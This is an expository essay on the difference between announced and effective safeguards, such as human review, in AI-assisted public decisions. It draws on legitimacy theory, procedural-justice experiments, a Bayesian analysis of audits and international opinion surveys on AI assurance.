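# Perceived and actual safeguards as the basis of legitimacy for AI deployment

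## What legitimacy, trust and safeguards mean, and how appearance and fact can differ

Companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. They often announce safeguards when they introduce these systems. A safeguard is a measure for preventing, catching or correcting harm from the system, such as an audit, an appeals process or a technical filter. Human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop what the system produces, is also a safeguard. People accept AI more readily when they hear that a safeguard is in place, but the safeguard can still be ineffective. Research on the legitimacy of AI therefore has to distinguish what people believe about a safeguard from what it does.

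Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that reads each application and proposes to grant or refuse it. The office announces that an official reviews every decision, which reassures claimants, but they cannot watch the review. The same announcement could describe an official who reads the whole file, telephones a former employer and overturns a bad refusal, or one who has ninety seconds, half the file and a manager who treats every disagreement with the system as a delay.

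Nevada has something close to this arrangement. The Nevada Independent reported in 2026 that the state's employment agency was introducing a Google tool to draft rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals. A state referee must sign off on each ruling, and the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, promised "human review with everything that we do". The contract requires the tool to produce rulings that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. If the tool only just met this standard, the referee would have to catch an error in one ruling out of ten, during a review that takes 10 to 30 minutes.

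Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Requests the model rates as risky go to an official. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, describes the official's decision as the "ultimate safeguard". Other requests can go through automatically, so officials check only those that might be refused.

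A *stated safeguard* is one that a deployer or government says exists, whether or not it works. A *presumed safeguard* is a check that claimants assume exists, though nobody has told them so. A *working safeguard* measurably reduces the harm it is meant to reduce. A safeguard is *verifiable* if someone independent of the deployer can check that it exists and what effect it has. The same review can be stated, working and verifiable, or it can be only stated.

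### Legitimacy, trust and acceptance

"Legitimacy" has two senses that are often confused. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a deployment is rightful and that they should accept it. Social scientists measure it with surveys, and philosophers usually call it descriptive legitimacy. A deployment has *normative legitimacy* if it is rightful by a defensible standard, whatever people believe.

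The belief-based sense owes most to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that "the basis of every system of authority" is a belief held by those who obey. He wanted to explain why some social orders last, and thought that faith in an order holds it together better than self-interest or habit does. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, Azizzadeh and Au, 2025) quotes Mark Suchman's 1995 definition as the usual one for organisations. Under that definition, an organisation is legitimate if people generally perceive its actions as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms of their society. By either account, the office with the ninety-second review is as legitimate as the careful one as long as claimants cannot tell them apart.

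The political theorist David Beetham objected to this in 1991, arguing that power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people subject to it. Suppose claimants think that nobody should lose a benefit until someone has weighed the case. A hurried signature fails their own standard, even if they believe the office is meeting it. Stephens and colleagues make a similar point by comparison with a speeding driver, who breaks the law whether or not the police notice.

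*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) applies the distinction between perceived and actual legitimacy to automated decisions. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is criticizing the practice itself, not describing public opinion. Public belief is also an unreliable guide to the facts, since Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the gap to be especially wide for automated systems because people stop questioning a system once it is part of daily life, software seems objective, and much of it is proprietary and hard for outsiders to inspect. They still think perceived legitimacy is useful to measure, since a system that loses public support may not survive, which gives critics some leverage over those who run it.

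They add a complication for anyone who hopes that a working safeguard would settle the matter. Accuracy and fairness concern how someone uses power, whereas legitimacy in their sense concerns who may hold it at all. The benefits office may already have lawful authority to decide claims. But a vendor whose software shapes those decisions has acquired a new kind of influence over claimants, and a review that caught every wrong refusal would not explain why the vendor should have it. A working safeguard is at most part of normative legitimacy. (Whether acceptance that rests on a mistaken belief can confer any legitimacy is a further moral question.)

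Trust is more about reliance than about having the right to act. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual psychological definition of trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trustworthiness* is the set of qualities that make a system or institution deserve that trust. A system can have these qualities without a reputation for them, and vice versa. The paper also separates trust as an attitude from trusting behaviour. In one cross-cultural study that supports this distinction, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. Questionnaires and records of behaviour may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same safeguard.

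Some philosophers argue that trust in AI makes no sense because "people trust people, not technology". If they are right, an announcement of human review offers claimants a person to trust, which an accuracy figure cannot do.

*Acceptance*, finally, is agreement to the use of an AI system for some purpose. Researchers measure it by a rating, a choice or actual use. In a benefits office, actual use may be the weakest of these measures, because people who need the money will apply whatever they think of the software. In Nevada, the agency also does not need their consent to put an appeal through the tool.

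### Apparent and actual human involvement

In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) ask whether it matters that a human *appears* to be involved in a decision, independently of whether one is, which earlier writing on "humans in the loop" had not considered. They count a human as in the loop if a machine first sorts the cases and a person then has some meaningful influence over particular ones, up to overriding the machine, so the programmers who built the system do not count.

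Systems fall into four kinds, depending on whether a human appears to play a meaningful role and whether one actually does. In *manifest humanity* a human visibly does, as when a doctor uses imaging software but makes the diagnosis. In *full automation* no human is involved and none appears to be. In *skeuomorphic humanity* people think a human is deciding when none is. (A skeuomorph is a once-useful feature kept as ornament, like the shutter click of a phone camera.) The apparent decision-maker may be a chatbot that passes for a person, or a real person with no power to decide. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who delivers a refusal, listens to the objection and then explains that nobody at the counter can make an exception. In *faux automation* people work behind a system that appears automatic. Google's Duplex, an assistant that telephones businesses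 to make bookings, needed a human to step in on about 15 per cent of the calls that the software had begun.

These mismatches do harm by misdirecting appeals and complaints, as when a claimant pleads with a clerk who has no power to help, or users blame an algorithm for a hidden moderator's mistake. They also hinder public debate, because people cannot sensibly discuss whether they want a class of decisions automated if they do not know which ones already are. But Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do not condemn every mismatch. A care robot, for example, may comfort a patient precisely because it seems human. They also point out that judges must step aside over the mere appearance of bias, because appearances affect public confidence in courts.

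In 2018, European data-protection regulators wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and that the overseer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision". That would disqualify the clerk, but not an official in the benefits office who can overturn a refusal yet is too rushed, or too deferential to the software, to spot the wrong ones. *Strange Loops* sorts systems by whether a human has influence, but judging a safeguard also requires knowing whether that influence reduces harm.

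### Four cases

Belief in a safeguard and the effect of the safeguard can vary separately. In the benefits office the combinations look like this:

| | The review works | The review does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimants believe in it** | Officials overturn most wrong refusals, and claimants count on them to do so. | Officials approve whatever the system proposes, and claimants think they are checking it. |
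| **Claimants do not know of it or do not believe in it** | Officials overturn most wrong refusals, but claimants have never heard of the review or think it a sham. | Officials approve whatever the system proposes, and claimants suspect as much. |

Medicine offers an example of a safeguard that people trust and that may work. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* imagines a hospital where doctors review treatment plans from an AI tool, DocBot, much as the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If the doctors catch the dangerous plans, the patients' confidence is well founded. But the oversight could also fail without any patient noticing, leaving them to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Suppose DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctors, on their own, 80 per cent. Doctors who always followed their own judgement would make the hospital less accurate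 than if it relied on DocBot alone. To make it more accurate, they must know which plans to overrule.

Health insurance offers an example of a safeguard that people believe in but that does not work. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the consultant Bryan Driscoll in The Nevada Independent, points to lawsuits against UnitedHealth Group and Cigna over automated denials of medical claims, in which human review meant doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. No one can read a medical file in that time, so a patient who assumed that a doctor had read the claim was relying on a presumed safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers lack the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. It proposes testing reviewers' actual power, for instance by examining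 the quality of their overrides and whether they could change outcomes.

Duplex may illustrate a safeguard that works but is unknown. If its hidden staff rescued calls that the software was about to botch, they protected people who didn't know anyone was there. People can also know about a safeguard but not believe in it, so an office with a bad reputation will get no credit for a scrupulous review.

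The referees' sign-off in Nevada could still become an example of the remaining case, a safeguard that neither works nor convinces anyone. Driscoll predicts that the referees will grow so comfortable with the tool that their review becomes a formality. The sign-off would then fail on both counts if claimants also doubted it.

Real systems, such as the British one, are harder to place than these examples suggest. The department mixes the model's referrals with a random comparison group and does not tell officials which requests the model flagged, which is a sensible precaution against deference to the model. Campaigners are not persuaded, and complain in Computer Weekly of a "wall of secrecy". The DWP assessment does not show who is right about the officials' review, because it counts a referral as correct whenever the official refuses payment, even if the refusal is wrong.

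*Safety theater* means safeguards that reassure people but do little to reduce harm. The term adapts "security theater", which the security technologist Bruce Schneier coined for security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some uses of it, such as the electronic ankle tags that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction, a risk of about one in 375,000. The tags mostly calm parents, whose fear exceeds the danger, and so bring their sense of the risk closer to the actual risk. More often, such theater makes people feel safer than they are.

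Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people's feeling of security tends to converge with the facts when they have enough examples to learn from and not too much emotion in the way. If a burglar alarm is useless, people can soon tell from crime rates. They can't easily tell whether an antiterrorism system works if there were no attacks before it and none after. Benefit claimants are closer to the second case, because each of them sees only one decision, or perhaps two, and never the office's error rate.

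### What a study has to vary

To learn whether acceptance depends on a safeguard working or only on its announcement, a researcher has to vary the announcement and the effectiveness independently. Write A(*s*, *w*) for average acceptance among claimants, where *s* is 1 if the office announces a review and 0 if it does not, and *w* is 1 if the review works and 0 if it does not. Then

- A(1, 0) − A(0, 0) is the effect of announcing a review that does nothing;
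- A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) is what a working review adds once the office has announced it.

Suppose 40 per cent of claimants accept the system when the office has no working review and announces none, 60 per cent accept it when the office announces a review that does not work, and 60 per cent accept it when the announced review works. The announcement then accounts for the whole gain. If the last figure were 75 per cent, the review's effectiveness would add another 15 percentage points.

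Claimants can respond to a review's effectiveness only if they have some way to notice it, such as their own experience of having errors corrected or published results that they can believe. In a brief study that gives them no such way, equal acceptance of the working and the empty review shows little more than that participants couldn't tell the two apart. Telling participants that the review catches nine errors in ten doesn't solve this problem. It is useful to vary that statement, but doing so tests how people respond to being told about effectiveness, not how they respond to effectiveness itself.

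Most studies vary only whether participants are told that a human reviews the AI, without specifying how well the review works. Participants presumably assume that it does work. This is why In-Mind can report strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that the human reduces risk. Experiments that only count reviewers' errors have the opposite gap, because they don't measure what the people affected think.

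The common research designs differ in how much of this they can study. In a survey, a sample of people give their opinions, but the survey doesn't by itself vary anything. In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read and rate different versions of a scenario, such as one with an official's review and one without. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researcher varies at random, so the researcher can estimate the effect of each feature. In a field study, researchers observe what people do or say in a real deployment, where the review may actually succeed or fail. But unless the office agrees to vary the review or the announcement at random, other differences between offices may explain the result.

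## Why a stated safeguard can raise acceptance without working

Long before AI was used to make decisions, psychologists studied how people in courts and workplaces react to the way an authority decides. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began research on *procedural justice*, the fairness of a procedure as distinct from that of its result. MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) reviews the large literature that followed. People who regard a procedure as fair accept its results more readily, even when they lose. They particularly value *voice*, the chance to tell their side of the story.

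Perceived fairness can predict what people do as well as what they say. Allan Lind and three colleagues examined civil cases in American federal courts in nine states, where litigants had to go through arbitration but could reject the award and go to trial. Litigants' views of the procedure's fairness predicted their choice better than the size of the award did (the standardised coefficients were 0.47 and 0.20, where 0 means no association). The link to behaviour was weaker in a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. Fair treatment predicted whether they accepted the outcome (0.32) but hardly predicted whether they complied (0.06).

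In the arbitration hearings, the litigants could hope to persuade the arbitrator. Thibaut and Walker's theory implies that people would not value a hearing that could change nothing, at least once they found out. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision from control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, and thought that people want the second because it improves their chances. Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also learn from procedures where they stand in a group. Someone who gets a courteous hearing learns that the authority takes them seriously, and that may matter to them even if they lose. On this view, a hearing that cannot change the decision can raise acceptance by itself.

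### Voice after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this directly in a 1990 experiment that MacCoun describes. Students did a simulated job in which the experimenter set their workload under one of three randomly assigned procedures. Some students had no say. Others heard a demanding tentative workload and gave their views, and the experimenter then set one closer to what students wanted. The rest were told that the workload was final but that the experimenter would still welcome their comments. He listened, then calmly repeated his decision.

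Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke after it also rated the procedure significantly fairer than those who never spoke. If fairness ratings measure acceptance, A(1, 0) was higher than A(0, 0), and A(1, 1) was higher than both. The difference between A(1, 1) and A(1, 0) is harder to interpret, because students who spoke early also saw the experimenter give way, and some of their extra approval may have been for the lighter workload.

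Unlike most claimants facing a sham review, these students knew that their comments came too late. Lind and colleagues therefore expected voice to raise fairness ratings even more when a decision-maker "actively hides the ineffectiveness" of what people say. They also found that students who spoke after the decision felt more in control than those who had no say, although speaking gave them no control. If some students valued the hearing because they overestimated their influence, Thibaut and Walker may have been partly right about the motive. The motive might matter to an office only once claimants learned that the review was a sham, because the feeling of having been treated with respect could survive that discovery better than a belief in influence.

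### When voice backfires

Robert Folger's 1977 experiment is an early source for the idea of voice. *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018) recounts how ten-year-old boys worked for a reward that a "manager" of their own age then divided. Some boys could tell the manager how they wanted it divided, and others had to stay silent. When the manager divided it unequally, the boys who had spoken were more satisfied with their share. They also thought the procedure was fairer, whether or not the manager had kept more than half.

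Folger's research is also associated with the opposite reaction, the *frustration effect*, in which people who speak without changing the outcome end up more resentful than people who were never asked. Folger later proposed that people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got, which helps explain the effect. An invitation to comment can make a better outcome easier to imagine, and people may take it as a promise that someone will consider their answer.

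Grocke and colleagues' own experiment produced something like both reactions. They had 160 children, aged three and five, play a game with two puppets, who chose between two sets of stickers. In one set everybody got two. In the other, one puppet got three, the other puppet two and the child only one, and the puppets always chose that set. Depending on the version of the game, they ignored the child, asked for an opinion and overruled it, gave a reason as well ("it's my birthday today"), or also asked the child to agree. Children of both ages protested less when the puppets asked them to agree. The three-year-olds, however, protested less than the five-year-olds when the puppets ignored them and more when the puppets asked for their opinion, perhaps because the puppets then disregarded it. (The researchers left out three children who kept refusing to agree, which slightly flatters the version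 that asked for agreement.)

Whether a hearing that cannot change the decision calms people or angers them depends partly on the outcome. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 studies in *An integrative framework* and found that fair procedure typically matters more to people who do badly. Claimants who are granted a benefit have little reason to think about the review, so the office most needs its announcement to work on those it refuses.

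The effect of a stated safeguard also depends on what else people know. According to *fairness heuristic theory*, which Lind developed with Kees van den Bos, people who must rely on an authority want to know whether they can trust it, and they judge by its procedures when they lack better evidence. In experiments, voice had less effect when people already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or knew what others had received. Most claimants know neither. The theory may also explain a result that procedural-justice researchers found awkward. In 1993 Jeffery Mondak told some Americans that the Supreme Court was scrupulous in its procedures, and found no effect on how legitimate they thought it was. MacCoun discounts the experiment because Mondak could change only what people heard about the Court, not how it behaved. But a study of stated safeguards should vary what people hear, and the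 lack of effect makes sense if they had already made up their minds about the Court. Announcing a review might do as little for a government department with a long record of scandal.

People also give less weight to procedure when they have strong convictions about the right answer. In a study by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people given independent evidence that a defendant was innocent called a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Suspicion of bias also worsens people's reactions to a procedure. In *How do people react to negative procedures?*, Van Prooijen and colleagues found that people who were denied a say while somebody else got one reacted most negatively when they had reason to think the experimenter favoured the other person.

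The soothing effect is therefore most likely for a claimant who deals with the office once, gets a polite hearing and doesn't know how others fared. Frustration is more likely for a welfare adviser who has helped with two hundred objections and never seen one succeed. Timing may also matter. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one that would get them the best result, but afterwards judged it by how it had treated them. A survey about a hypothetical AI system measures people's views at the earlier stage, so it may understate how much they will later value courtesy and overstate how much they will care whether the review works.

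### Why a human's presence reassures

Voice gives claimants at least some experience of the procedure. They may never meet the reviewer in an announced review, so the statement has to persuade them by itself. The *elaboration likelihood model*, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, describes two ways it could do so. People who take the *central route* examine the content of a message. They might ask whether the reviewer sees the whole file, or how many refusals reviewers overturn. People who take the *peripheral route* respond to cues that are weak evidence of the message's quality, such as the warmth or prestige of its source. The central route requires both motivation and ability. People can use both routes at once, but the peripheral route usually dominates as a decision becomes more uncertain.

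Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, use the model to explain why customers of a German savings bank followed AI investment advice more closely when a banker had the final say over it. They attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust rather than to a belief that the banker improved the advice. They also point out that involving a human could put customers off, because they might expect the human to make the AI's advice less consistent or might see the human touch as a sales tactic.

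According to the model, claimants at the benefits office who take the central route should respond differently to a human review that catches nine errors in ten than to one that catches one in ten, provided they believe the figures. If claimants respond mainly to the word "human" as a cue, the figures should make little difference.

Some people who find a human reassuring are responding to more than a cue, though. The In-Mind article, by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, lists things that people expect a human to contribute. Most obviously, they expect someone to notice and correct the AI's errors. They also expect empathy and attention to individual circumstances, and tend to think humans are better at tasks that call for subjective judgement. They expect an explanation if they ask for one, and someone to blame if the decision goes wrong. They think a human is easier to talk to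 and perhaps to persuade, which makes the decision seem open to challenge. Even a human with a purely symbolic role can make an AI system feel more familiar, much as the picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

Announcing a review encourages claimants to expect all of these things, but an official can meet one expectation and fail the others. To correct errors, officials need time and the skill to tell good proposals from bad ones. To explain a refusal, they need to understand how the system arrived at it, and in the hospital example the doctor may find DocBot's reasoning as opaque as the patient does. Contesting a decision before someone who can't change it, like the motor-vehicle clerk, is pointless. Blame is the easiest expectation to meet badly, because an office can hold an official responsible for a decision over which that official had no real influence, which leaves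 the claimant without a remedy.

Langer, Baum and Laux add that these attitudes may change as people get used to AI and as the systems improve. A claimant who has had clear explanations from a chatbot may not think that only a human can give them.

### Announcements as cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true, and the receiver can't check it. Suppose 100 deployers use AI to make similar decisions. All 100 announce that they have a safeguard, but only 40 of the safeguards work. A careful claimant who hears one deployer's announcement learns nothing about whether that deployer's safeguard works, so the chance that it does is still 40 per cent.

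Now suppose an auditor examines all 100 and passes 95 per cent of the working safeguards and 20 per cent of the others. That means 38 working and 12 non-working safeguards pass, so the chance that one with a pass works is 38 out of 50, or 76 per cent. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(works | pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) ÷ P(pass).

With these figures, that is 0.95 × 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.76. A laxer auditor might pass just as many working safeguards, but also 80 per cent of those that don't work.

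| What the claimant learns | Working safeguards that qualify | Non-working safeguards that qualify | Chance that a qualifying safeguard works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer announces a safeguard | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| It passes the strict audit | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| It passes the lax audit | 38 | 48 | 44% |

Both audits are equally good at recognising a working safeguard. They differ in how often they fail a bad one, and this accounts for the whole gap between 76 and 44 per cent. What matters is the ratio between the two pass rates. It is 4.75 for the strict audit, about 1.2 for the lax one and exactly 1 for the announcement. A certificate from the lax auditor is therefore worth only slightly more than the deployer's word, though it may look much more impressive. (Whether real AI audits are more like the strict one or the lax one is a separate question.)

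This calculation applies to someone who knows how freely deployers make announcements. Most people don't know this, and may assume that an office would rarely mention a review unless it had a proper one. Suppose a claimant correctly believes that 40 per cent of safeguards work, but also believes that 90 per cent of deployers with working safeguards announce them and only 10 per cent of the rest do. After hearing an announcement, the claimant will put the chance that the safeguard works at 36 out of 42, or 86 per cent, when the true chance is 40 per cent. The claimant's reasoning is correct, but it starts from a mistaken idea of how deployers behave. An announcement can therefore raise acceptance even among people who try to weigh the evidence, so the peripheral route is not the only explanation.

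Penalties for false statements would make an announcement more informative. If they deterred half of the deployers with non-working safeguards, the chance that an announced safeguard worked would rise from 40 out of 100 to 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent. But an office that promises a review and has an official glance at every file has said nothing false. To deter it, the law would have to penalise false claims about how well the review works, and somebody would have to measure that.

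### Why organisations supply appearances

Once most deployers announce a safeguard, a deployer that stays silent looks as if it has something to hide. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of pressure in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt offices, plans and procedures partly because their society regards these as the mark of a proper organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve the work. When the official procedure would interfere with daily business, organisations often *decouple* the two. They keep the procedure on paper, let staff carry on much as before, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference.

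In a benefits office, this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. A director promises human review because every respectable agency has it. To clear a backlog, a manager sets a target of forty files a day, which reviewers can meet only by approving nearly everything. Nobody counts the errors they miss, since nobody's job depends on the number, and the director keeps describing the review in good faith.

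Other authorities use empty procedures knowingly. A collaborator of MacCoun's once watched lawyers agree a settlement with a judge, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client wanted her "day in court". The judge put on his robe, sat her in the witness chair of an empty courtroom and heard her story, and she accepted the settlement. In another case, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between customers and claims adjusters more formal, hoping the formality would lead fewer customers to contest their claims. MacCoun thinks researchers have paid too little attention to such uses, and that studying authorities could show whether they choose empty procedures out of self-interest or because they need the symbolism themselves.

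Even legal duties can encourage *symbolic compliance*, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied in American workplaces. Civil rights law forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do about it. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, which showed their commitment to the law but left them free to decide how much would change. Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande found that the people who handled complaints inside companies tended to treat them as management or personality problems rather than as possible violations of rights.

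The EU's AI Act leaves room for something similar because, according to Langer, Baum and Laux, it could have given clearer guidance on what the oversight it requires should achieve. Deployers can most easily show compliance through records such as job titles, training certificates and signature logs. Lawmakers also have an interest in acceptance. Promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI is one of the aims in the Act's first recital, and a visible human overseer serves that aim whether or not they catch errors.

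Even courts can fail to recognize a hollow procedure. Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Erlanger found in 1999 that American judges had come to treat grievance procedures as evidence that an employer was behaving fairly. Personnel professionals had recommended these procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts endorsed that idea. Employers followed this advice, and as the procedures became common, judges began to accept them as what a fair employer does.

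## What opinion surveys show

Large majorities say in surveys that safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI. The largest study of the subject is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each person answered questions about one of four topics: AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, AI that generates content, or AI in general.

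The survey asked whether each of eight "assurance mechanisms" would make people more willing to trust the system. On average, 83 per cent agreed. The right to keep one's data out of the system had the most support, at 86 per cent. Human power to correct or override the output, monitoring for accuracy, staff training and laws on responsible use each had 84 per cent. These measures would protect people in very different ways, and some probably much better than others, so the similar scores suggest that respondents were endorsing safeguards in general rather than judging what each would achieve.

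Assurance by an independent third party ranked lowest, at 74 per cent. This counts against the hope that people will reward deployers for safeguards that outsiders can check. It may have ranked lowest partly because the idea is unfamiliar. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the British government, describes focus groups with 35 people who had never heard the term "AI assurance". Once they understood it, they wanted an independent and expert body to provide it, and did not trust a profit-seeking developer to vouch for its own product.

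The accounting firm KPMG, which helped fund the Melbourne study, sells assurance, so it benefits commercially from the finding that assurance builds trust. The university says that its team worked independently, and the low score for third parties is not a result that a seller of outside checks would have wanted. The wording of the question is a bigger problem. "More willing" could mean much more willing or barely more, and the researchers counted "somewhat agree" as agreement. Respondents also had to imagine the safeguard in place, and presumably imagined one that worked. In the notation used earlier, they were comparing A(1, 1) with A(0, 0), so their answers don't separate the effect of announcing a review from the effect of the review working.

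### Belief in safeguards as a predictor of trust

Gillespie and colleagues also examined which attitudes best predict trust in AI. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions at once, so a factor can predict acceptance both directly and through trust. Their model has four such factors. The first two columns of figures below come from the study, and the other two are calculated from them.

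| Factor | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Link with acceptance through trust | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional (safeguards suffice, confidence in institutions) | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits of AI | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI and training in it | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks of AI | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

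The institutional factor's link to trust is 0.62, and trust's link to acceptance is 0.43, so the institutional factor's indirect link to acceptance is 0.62 × 0.43, or 0.27. Adding its direct link of 0.17 gives a total of 0.44. Worry about risks predicts very little once the other factors are controlled for. Together the factors explain 79 per cent of the variation in trust.

The institutional factor combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with the belief that governments, companies and other bodies will use AI in the public interest. It does not measure which safeguards a country has or whether they reduce harm, so the 0.62 should not be read as the effect of good safeguards. A successful advertising campaign for a useless inspection regime would raise the factor, while repairing the regime without telling the public would not. Gillespie and colleagues conclude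 that an "effective regulatory framework" matters for the adoption of AI, but their data are equally consistent with the conclusion that a persuasive framework matters, whether or not it is effective.

The model is also correlational, so the influence could run the other way, with people who already like AI inferring that the rules must be good enough. The questions overlap too, since one item in the safeguards measure is whether there are "enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is close to whether the person trusts it. Some people also agree with most survey statements. In India, 73 per cent called existing safeguards adequate, and most people also said there was too much regulation. These answers are consistent with each other, but a tendency to agree may partly explain them.

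Income gives another reason for caution. Among people on high incomes, 69 per cent considered current regulation sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of those on low incomes. The mix of countries may explain some of this gap, but rich and poor people in the same country live under the same AI laws, so their different views must come largely from other factors, such as how much they expect to gain from AI or how institutions have treated them.

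### Rising demand for laws and human control

The British evidence comes from a better sample. *How do people feel about AI?*, a joint survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, drew its 3,513 respondents in late 2024 from a panel that recruits members at random. Of these, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the 2022/23 survey. The same was true of procedures for appealing against decisions for 65 per cent, and of information about how an AI system had reached a decision for 61 per cent. The share of people concerned about the use of AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44 to 59 per cent between the two surveys.

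The institute polled another 1,928 adults in late 2025, this time only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89 per cent thought it important to regulate AI independently and 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing. But 84 per cent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Parker, an associate director of the institute, uses the results to argue for stricter rules.

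Daniel Stone's *The UK AI Compass* (2026) found the same mixture of demand and distrust in December 2025. When they had to choose, 85 per cent of British adults wanted strong laws to make AI safe, and 10 per cent preferred to let companies innovate without more rules. Yet 80 per cent did not trust the government to control AI, so at least 65 per cent must hold both views. Not just any new law would be likely to reassure this group. Many of the 72 per cent who say that regulation would make them more comfortable may be thinking of regulation that works, and the announcement of a real Act could disappoint them.

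Swiss data show how attitudes changed around the arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put the same questions to 1,514 people early in 2022 and to 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked about seven kinds of decision, and acceptance fell significantly in four of them. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The researchers also offered four levels of human control:

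- a human decides without AI;
- a human decides with help from AI;
- AI decides, but a human can intervene;
- AI decides alone.

Support for the first option rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Baumann and colleagues describe this as part of a growing demand for human oversight, but people who want a human to decide without AI are not asking for an overseer. A benefits office that adds an official's signature to an automated decision is offering them the third option, which they have turned down. (Other things changed in those 17 months as well, so the survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the shift.)

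Americans are just as keen on safeguards. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* draws on a survey of 1,690 adults in June 2026. It found that 89 per cent thought AI companies should have to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent third-party review of these models to be compulsory. Support for publishing the results was almost the same among Democrats (90 per cent) and Republicans (88 per cent). Outside review had much more support than in the Melbourne study, perhaps because the questions differed. Verasight asked about compulsory review of the most powerful models, while Gillespie and colleagues asked what would increase respondents' own trust, and people can think a review necessary without expecting it to make them more trusting.

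Support is lower when a poll offers an alternative. In a poll of American voters by AIPI, an advocacy institute, 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Many of these voters could still approve of either.

### How many people presume that safeguards exist

There seems to be no representative count of people who assume, without needing an announcement, that somebody has already tested an AI product. The nearest direct evidence comes from the British focus groups, whose members assumed that companies test their products and that regulators impose rules, but had little interest in the details. They supposed that someone would "inspect" AI products, as well-known inspectors in Britain do for schools and banks, but did not say who would do it or what they would look for. They judged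 products mainly by brand, whether friends used them and how well made they looked.

Thinks Insight & Strategy found that the reassurance participants needed depended on the stakes. Nobody needed to hear about checks before unlocking a phone with facial recognition. For self-driving cars, knowing about the checks was not enough, and many participants wanted to see other people use the cars first. Most, however, would accept a certificate without further information if the body behind it was independent and expert. The study had 35 participants, so it shows how people reason about safeguards but not how common each view is.

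An earlier British study, BritainThinks' *AI Governance* (2022), had broadly similar findings. Its 41 focus-group members found it hard to say what governance they expected for complicated uses of AI. They wanted principles that apply elsewhere, such as fairness and accountability, to apply here too. They also expected governance to develop ahead of the public's understanding, in effect leaving the matter to others.

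The Melbourne figures allow a rough estimate of how common such presumptions are. Across the 47 countries, 83 per cent of people knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, but 43 per cent agreed that existing regulation and safeguards were adequate. Even if all of the 17 per cent who knew of such rules agreed, at least 26 per cent of all respondents thought the safeguards adequate without knowing of any. In the Czech Republic, where awareness was lowest, 5 per cent knew of such rules and 36 per cent thought the safeguards adequate, so the equivalent minimum was 31 per cent.

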